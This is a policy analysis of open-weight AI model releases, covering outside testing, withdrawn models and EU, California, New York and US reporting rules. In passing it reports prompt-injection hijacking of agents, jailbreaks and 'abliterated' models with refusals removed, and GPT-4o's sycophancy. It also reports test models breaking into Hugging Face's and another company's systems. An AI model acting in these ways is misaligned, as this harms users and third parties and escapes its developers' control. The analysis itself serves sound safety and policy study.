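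Much of this reasoning comes from computer security. François and colleagues quote CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as saying that security experts agree that publishing tools both sides can use helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. The comparison between software and model weights works better for finding faults than for fixing them. A programmer can correct the faulty line in a program, and automatic updates then deliver the correction to most users. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them everything a model will do. Developers usually fix a fault with more training, which produces new weights that each holder must choose to install.

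François and colleagues also stress that safety depends at least as much on the whole product as on the model inside it, and they use this to argue for better open tools, such as filters that anybody can add. This is a fair point about hospitals and software companies, which want those tools. It's less reassuring about a person who runs only the model at home, because if most of the safety is in the product, very little of it applies to that person's copy.

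As a group, the participants were not neutral. François's co-authors include staff of Meta, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models, and Mozilla and Columbia paid for the event. A year earlier, the two funders had coordinated an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The argument may still be right, and the examples below give it some support.

### Research that needed the weights

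François and colleagues single out Gemma Scope, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024 for Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models. It is a collection of sparse autoencoders. Each of these is a small extra network that breaks part of a model's internal activity into separate features, which a person may be able to recognise as a topic, say, or a tone of voice. Other researchers can use the collection because they can run Gemma 2 themselves. (Here the developer's own staff built the tools, so this is an example of outsiders building on a company's work, not of outsiders catching a company out.)

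Much of the evidence for heavier reporting also comes from open-weight models. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure how much refusals conceal in Llama and Qwen only because Meta and Alibaba had released the weights. Without open weights, people would know far less about how easily refusals can be removed. AISI notes that its Model Transparency team needs weights for some of its work.

Outsiders with weights can also correct a developer's claims. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors instead of using DeepSeek's service. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its own set-up, then used tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro matched closed models from about two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public test of science knowledge, where GPT-5.5 scored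 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model can't do well on a private test by having seen the answers in its training text.

The British and American evaluators had more difficulty testing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. According to NIST, Moonshot's hosting limited them to some of their hacking tests. Their overall rating of the model's hacking ability therefore comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the ratings of the other models. Early testing through a hosted service is useful, but less thorough than the weights would allow.

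None of this work required public weights. Moonshot could have given CAISI a copy in confidence, and Meta could have done the same for Dombrowski's team. But a developer that picks its own examiners can leave out inconvenient ones, and it will probably never hear of the graduate student with a good idea. Public release avoids both problems. The scrutiny argument therefore supports giving many more people access to the weights more strongly than it supports giving them to everybody at once.

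### What outsiders found

In September 2025 the US government published tests of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the three, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted for them to find. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

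People had been able to download R1-0528 for about four months by then, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January. The evaluators had an interest in the result, because they were carrying out a White House plan for competing with China, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But anyone who doubts the 94% figure can download the model and check it, which is a point in favour of openness.

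FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. When they used jailbreaks, it complied in 98% to 100% of cases in each area they tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. One of the jailbreaks was already public and worked without changes, although it had been made for the previous model, V3.2.

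That last result counts against the scrutiny argument. An outsider had found a flaw and published it, and DeepSeek then released a stronger model with the same flaw. Struppek and colleagues also did all their testing through DeepSeek's API, so they didn't need the weights to find the flaw. If DeepSeek had hosted the model for a few weeks before releasing the weights, the same team could have found the problem while DeepSeek could still withhold them.

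Open-weight models don't have to be weak against jailbreaks, since OpenAI found gpt-oss safe in about 98% of its tests against known ones. Resistance seems to depend on how much effort a developer makes. DeepSeek's efforts hadn't visibly improved its models' resistance by November 2026, when Concordia AI found that jailbreaks still sharply lowered the safety scores of the August version of V4 Pro. The three teams ran different tests, so their figures don't form a trend. DeepSeek did pay for Concordia AI's assessment, possibly in part because of a year of bad publicity, though it hasn't said so.

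#### Kimi K3, tested days before the weights

The assessment of Kimi K3 is a better test of what scrutiny can change, because it came out a few days before the weights were due. NIST reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot went ahead with the release.

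Some of the evidence was in Moonshot's favour. On a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the top closed models did so on an average of 20. The simulated network also had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. However, K3's release clearly raised the best score for a downloadable model on the same set of flaws, from 24% to 32%. Three months later, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the July results contributed to that decision, scrutiny improved K3.1 Pro but did not change K3, which had already been released.

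Competitors also scrutinise models after release. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a report that Anthropic published in late September. Anthropic argued that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anybody could download and modify it. A rival has the money and skill to examine a model properly, but also an obvious interest in finding it dangerous.

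### From a known flaw to a corrected copy

With open weights, each holder has to hear about a repaired version, want it and install it. Nobody can manage this process centrally, because nobody has a list of the holders.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated Chinese open-weight models in the American economy and found that companies already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee is hostile to Chinese AI, but its finding would apply just as well to Llama or gpt-oss. It also concluded that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, so having the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a fault.

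Some copies of open models run on machines that their owners don't monitor closely. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) reports that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the controls of the big platforms. On hundreds of them, someone had removed the model's guardrails. Criminals could take over the servers and use the models for spam, phishing or disinformation.

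#### Copies that people altered on purpose

Releasing a repaired version does not fix copies whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (meaning that someone has edited the refusals out of the weights). Casper adds that people who make sexual images of children favour open models because they run offline, with little chance of moderation. Public scrutiny does not stop that kind of use, because nobody else can see it.

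The count of 7,000 measures uploads, not users, and many of the uploads are probably the same model in different file sizes. Plenty of the people who download them want a chatbot that will write violent fiction or swear. But the count does show that an attacker can easily find a model whose refusals someone else has already removed.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. OpenAI had already tested such a version, so the public could read roughly what the altered copies could do in biology and hacking. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. The public had to wait for outsiders to find out what altered copies of those models could do.

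### Trying to take back an open model

Microsoft made the clearest attempt to withdraw an open model. On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, whose largest version had 141 billion weights. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report in The Information relayed by Slashdot. The team said it had "accidentally missed" the safety testing. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft removed the model after a few hours, but several people had already downloaded it and posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

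Copies of WizardLM-2 were still online in July 2026, more than two years after its withdrawal. A copy of a Hugging Face page from that month, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, shows that a re-upload of the largest version had 9,808 downloads in a single month and lists five applications that use the model. Downloads don't equal users, since automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly. The model's licence lets anyone copy and redistribute it, so the people who reposted it did nothing wrong.

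In the same week, the outside testing firm Vijil ran the test that Microsoft had skipped, giving 9,900 prompts designed to provoke insults, threats and similar output to a copy of WizardLM-2. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives the model 98.33 out of 100, better than the 89.46 for the Mixtral model on which Microsoft had built it. OctoAI was hosting WizardLM-2 at the time, so it had an interest in a good result. WizardLM-2 did about as well as a smaller Mixtral model that Mistral AI had tuned to follow instructions. The table gives that smaller model 92.93 overall, but its nine category scores average about 98.5.

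In this case, public scrutiny replaced a missing safety test within days. This was safe because the danger was mild and the test results were good. If Vijil had found a severe problem, the copies would still have been available. Leaked files of the first LLaMA model had likewise kept circulating after Meta's takedown requests.

#### Google and Gemma

On 31 October 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. US Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented criminal allegations about her, along with links to news articles that didn't exist. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. But Google kept the model on its API, and people could still download the weights, as *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio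 after GOP senator’s complaint* notes.

Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied and sent Google a second letter, which her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025) quotes at length. She wrote that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications, and told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could shut down Gemini, its closed model, but it had no means of shutting down Gemma because developers already had the weights.

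Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio helped the people it was meant for, who had come across the model on a website and taken it for a source of facts. It isn't obvious that a fuller safety report would have prevented the episode, since developers already knew that small language models make things up, and the people who asked Gemma about a politician weren't going to read a model card. People who had downloaded the weights lost nothing, but VentureBeat couldn't get Google to say whether those who relied on Gemma inside AI Studio would lose their projects.

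### Closed models and the second chance

The argument for heavier reporting depends on the idea that a closed developer can finish its analysis after release, because it can still act on what it learns. OpenAI did almost exactly this in April 2025. On Thursday 24 April it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days.

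OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why its checks had failed. It had combined several changes to training, each of which looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

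Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery to its launch process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch. It also conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it notice what they miss. An open-weight developer that made the same mistake could publish a better version, but the flattering one would remain wherever people had installed it. The case also supports hosting a model before publishing its weights, since a few days of mass use exposed a fault that weeks of testing had missed.

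The developer's ability to change a closed model after release also has a drawback. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance and wrote little about it in the release notes. A counselling service that had built on GPT-4o would have found its assistant behaving differently over a weekend without knowing why. François and colleagues count protection from unexpected updates among the safety benefits of openness, and the GPT-4o update is a good example of the problem they describe.

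#### A forced withdrawal and a late report

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, then restored them on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, reported in October that the US Commerce Department had forced the withdrawal on 12 June through export controls. So a developer can withdraw a closed model from everyone and restore it less than three weeks later. But the argument for heavier reporting on open weights concerns a company that finds a fault in use and fixes it, which isn't what happened here. For people who worry about concentrated power, a government cutting off tools that customers depended on is also another reason to want a local copy.

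Google made worse use of the extra time a closed developer has. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. Because Google ran the model itself, an outsider who found something alarming in the card could still have persuaded it to add filters or restrict access, so the delay did less damage than it would have with open weights. But the public still used the model for those three weeks without the card's evidence. A closed developer that reports late has to monitor its service closely in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell whether it does.

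Outsiders can't retrain closed models or look inside them, but they can test the safeguards and publish the results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading closed models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. The developers of closed models can act on such results for every user at once. According to Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI reports a flaw to the developer if the developer can patch it, and otherwise warns everyone else.

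#### Harm that comes before the fix

CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems on its own in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI could stop its model, but the intrusion had already happened.

The model was still in testing, so a safety report published on launch day would have been too late to help Hugging Face. For models that can act on the internet by themselves, risk may begin inside the company months before release, though most discussion of reporting treats release as the starting point. This also applies to developers that plan to publish their weights, since they have to test the models first. The same problem arose less visibly with GPT-4o. Users got the old model back within days, but that came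 too late for anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment with the new model's encouragement.

### Which reports scrutiny can replace

Scrutiny after release works well enough on its own when finding a problem late does little harm. For example, CAISI corrected DeepSeek benchmark scores that had made V4 Pro look stronger than it was, but a buyer who believed them for a week or two lost nothing that mattered. Toxic language and a tendency to make things up are similar cases. For a model well below the frontier, requiring a long report on these subjects before release would mostly delay the release for testing that outsiders can easily do afterwards. Users would benefit more from a short, clear warning that they are likely to see.

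Outsiders find jailbreaks quickly, and a business can use their findings to add a filter to its own copy of the model. Attackers can use the same findings on unfiltered copies. Testing before release is therefore still worth doing, but a developer could get much of it from outsiders by hosting the model for a few weeks before releasing the weights and promising to act on what they report. The promise matters, because Moonshot hosted its model and had the findings but still published the weights on schedule.

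For dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, outside scrutiny after release can't replace analysis before it. METR's review of OpenAI's methods improved the gpt-oss tests because it happened while OpenAI could still withhold the weights, whereas the same advice a month later would have helped only with the next model.

Evaluators also focus mostly on the strongest models. NIST lists evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and CAISI also tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. All four were among the strongest Chinese models of their day. AISI chose the two models for its July comparison because they looked likely to lead the open-weight field. These priorities are sensible, but a medium-sized model trained specifically on virology papers could be on Hugging Face for a long time before anyone with the right expertise looked at it.

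In these cases, no outsider discovered after release that an open-weight model had a catastrophic ability its developer had missed. Developers might be judging well, or the models so far might have been too weak to have such abilities. Perhaps few people with laboratory skills have looked, or those who found something kept quiet for good reasons. The public record is not enough to distinguish these explanations. AISI says its hacking tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

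There is also no good figure for how many people replace a flawed copy when a better one comes out, although the argument that scrutiny leads to safer models depends on people doing so. Hugging Face could partly answer this by comparing monthly downloads of a faulty version before and after its developer posts a repaired one. That would miss copies on private machines and companies that downloaded the model only once, which are probably the slowest to update.

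## Laws and standards on reporting before weight release

A law could require developers to produce safety evidence while they can still act on it. The European Union and California already require developers of the largest models to report on them by the day of release, and New York will do so from January 2027. But the deadline is the same whether a model is hosted or its weights can be downloaded, and EU law exempts many open models from some documentation requirements. Irreversibility appears as a reason only in one sentence of the preamble to the EU's AI Act.

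### What the EU lifts for open models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, gives developers of these models four duties. They must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and test results, and show it to regulators on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

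The duties to document the model and to inform other companies do not apply if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Such developers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the recitals, in which EU legislators explain their reasons. The legislators thought that open models help research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already makes it highly transparent. They kept the copyright and training-data duties for open models because weights reveal little about the training data.

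The argument that releasing weights provides transparency is much stronger for architecture than for safety. Anyone can see from the files how many weights a model has, but not whether its developer tested if it could help make nerve agents, or what the results were. The documentation requirement that the Act waives covers those results. The waiver hardly matters for a small model that is too weak to pose a serious biological danger.

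The exemption also depends on the licence. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. A company that publishes weights under a restrictive licence must therefore give regulators more documentation than one that uses a permissive licence, although neither can take its model back.

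### Where the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk specific to the most advanced models that could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can add other models, and a developer can argue that its own is an exception, but not on the basis of safeguards it has added or plans to add. This limit covers closed models too, but it suits open weights particularly well because their safeguards may not last.

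Legislators ended the exemption here because they did not consider an open licence and a transparent model enough to excuse a developer from rules on systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. Notice can be due well before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. *Recital 112* describes this early notice as especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance may be harder to ensure after the release.

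The recital contains the argument from irreversibility in an official text. However, a recital explains the rules and doesn't create duties of its own, and the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission is the same for every model. The notice mainly contains an estimate of the computing power used, so the Commission learns from it that a large model is coming but not whether the model is dangerous.

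### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains what the duties on systemic risk involve. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more questions from the regulator. Özcan and colleagues noted that Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

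A company that signs must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places the model on the EU market. Offering a download counts as placing it on the market, and so does opening an API. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, with the safety margin used, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
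- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk once testers have drawn out the model's abilities as fully as they can;
- any reports from independent outside evaluators, whom the company must normally bring in;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

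This covers much of what proponents of fuller reporting want, though the full report goes to a regulator and not to the public. The Code also requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and lists fine-tuning as one of the methods. Those people can retrain an open-weight model, so the rule requires heavier testing before an open release, though it does not mention open release. Safeguards must also be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given the company's "release and distribution strategy".

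The Code's examples of safety measures include widening access in stages and not publishing the weights at first. The Code also requires companies to protect their weights against theft, but only until they publish them, and it exempts models less capable than one already available for download. This exemption is a simple form of marginal risk, and it makes sense because thieves have little reason to steal a model worse than a free alternative.

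The Code is stricter when a company wants to skip parts of the safety assessment on the grounds that its model is no riskier than an existing one. The company must know the existing model thoroughly, and that model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full assessment itself. A rival's downloadable model with a thin model card qualifies only if it predates the Code and the company has enough information to assess it properly. These conditions limit how much risk can build up through a series of releases that each seem to add little to the last, although models that predate the Code can serve as the comparison without a full assessment.

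The Code's safety chapter requires every developer it covers to monitor its models, and it suggests methods that would work for open weights, such as watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. Özcan and colleagues read the Code as steering open-weight developers towards safeguards before release and clear warnings to users, since monitoring is so difficult afterwards, but no passage in the chapter makes that distinction between developers.

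#### Three weeks late

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the company releases the model. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided the company promptly sends its justification for going ahead. With open weights, detailed test results could therefore reach the regulator three weeks after the public gets the model. The company must still finish the assessment before release, but the delay removes a chance for somebody else to find a mistake in it before the weights are public.

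The Code requires companies to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It sets no date for publication.

If a model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the Code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to ask for a recall and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For open weights, the threat of a fine is probably more useful than a recall, because a company has to consider that threat before it publishes the weights.

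### Later changes to a model

The Code requires a company to update its report when something seriously undermines the original justification. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident, or better test methods that show the first assessment was wrong. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

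For open weights, most of the value of an update lies in what it teaches about the next model.

The rules are less clear when a company hosts a model first and publishes the weights months later, as Moonshot and Meta have done. The model is already on the market, so the deadline for the original report has passed. Publishing the weights changes what people can do with the model and who can misuse it, which should undermine a justification written for a hosted service. On the most natural reading, the company therefore has to update its report. But the rule that requires the update to come first applies to a change "to a model", and the published weights may be identical to the hosted ones. The Code itself suggests staged release, so it is odd that the last stage, the only permanent one, has no clear deadline for the update.

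The rules mostly do not cover altered copies made by other people. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level.

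Tampering experiments show that an attacker can stay far below the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens of further training. A third of the original training would have been about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as much. Their models were too small for the Act to cover, but only the proportions matter here. Removing refusals takes even less training. A person who does this to a leading open-weight model and uploads the result won't have to report anything under these rules.

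The Commission set the limit because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications would change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of small ones and should cover them in its own assessment. So the burden of assessing them falls before release, although the guidelines don't put it that way.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the report can be a system card or model card, and covers basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their assessments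 of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats open and closed models alike. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers both a chatbot and a download. The bill does not require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, so a developer could report only on the model as released and still comply.

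New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same words. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, but its developer would not have to publish a transparency report for it in either state.

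In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature wrote that some models the law's threshold would miss, from smaller companies or behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law. It also wanted developers to take care in proportion to the foreseeable risk. A court or regulator could read that as asking for more care before an irreversible weight release, but the statute doesn't create a specific duty to report more.

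Both states also require the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains for New York. A company must therefore protect its weights until it releases them, but releasing them requires no more public reporting than offering the model through an API.

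The laws are weakest on what happens after release. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the 72 hours start only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. Developers of open-weight models will hear about fewer incidents, and companies that only host or build on their models aren't frontier developers under the Act. The state will probably learn less about open models after release than about closed ones, so it depends more on the report published with them.

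### From monitoring to a review that leaves open models out

In a 2024 report required by a presidential order, the federal agency NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them for the time being. Under its test for marginal risk, a risk counted against open weights only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open models already released. NTIA found that the available evidence could hardly show this for future models. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make an unsafe open release wise.

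The agency also wrote that, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the release. Monitoring still works if models improve in small steps, because people can use each release to anticipate the next. It works badly after a sudden jump, such as the one AISI saw in closed models' hacking skills in April 2026. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the order that led to the report, and that July Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal rule dealt specifically with open-weight models.

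In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, Lawfare reported. The argument from irreversibility supports this kind of interval. But in August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. He was cautious because the administration has kept most details secret.

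MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributed the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for the alleged use of American models' answers in training. The campaigners argued that open models help small companies compete. MacCarthy agrees, and thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't see why that should excuse them from a safety review.

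MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During security testing, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet and altered another company's systems. At the time of the article, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy thought it made no sense for that version to face less scrutiny just because the public could download it.

The usual objection is that reviewing safeguards is pointless if anybody can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning. This reply is weak because the company hosting a closed model can notice and cut off the customer. He could have answered that a review can test the model with its safeguards removed, and that the ease of removing them is a reason to do so.

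Another objection is that a government can't ban weights that have spread around the world. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though criminals still get guns. He adds that most people need a platform such as Hugging Face or a rented data centre, and American law can reach those. This argument is more convincing for very large models than for small ones. He concedes that foreign companies are hard to regulate, and suggests making compliance a condition of selling in the United States and seeking an agreement with China.

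MacCarthy wants equal treatment for open models and doesn't argue from the permanence of release, but the government's reliance on export controls supports such an argument. He writes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to take part face the threat of export controls. Such controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models in June, but they would achieve little once the public had the weights. If the government wants the power to keep an open model from the public, it has to review the model before release.

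### China

China's main rules on chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models, according to Özcan and colleagues. They focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour, so they don't replace a report on dangerous abilities before weights are released. DeepSeek's short-lived policy, which required separate approval for publishing weights, went well beyond them.

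### Why the rules differ

| Rule | What it asks of an open release, compared with a closed one | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models without systemic risk | Less documentation, including on tests | Open models help research and growth, and count as transparent |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | The same report and deadline, but in effect harder tests | Openness doesn't excuse serious risk |
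| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The same | California's legislators wanted transparency, and care in proportion to risk |
| US framework of June 2026 | Apparently nothing | Industry argued for competition |
| China's Interim Measures | The same | The rules are mainly about content and users' rights |

Only the Code calls for more reporting in practice, and it does so because outsiders can retrain an open-weight model. No law or standard in the table requires a longer report or an earlier deadline on the grounds that release is permanent.

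There are good reasons to apply the same reporting rules to open and closed models, because equal rules are simple to apply, they don't reward companies for keeping models closed, and closed models have also caused plenty of trouble. But a launch-day deadline for both has unequal effects, since a company can still change a closed model in response to outside criticism of its report but can't change copies of an open model that others have already downloaded. Only the EU requires an official notice before launch, and that notice mostly covers how much computing power was used in training.
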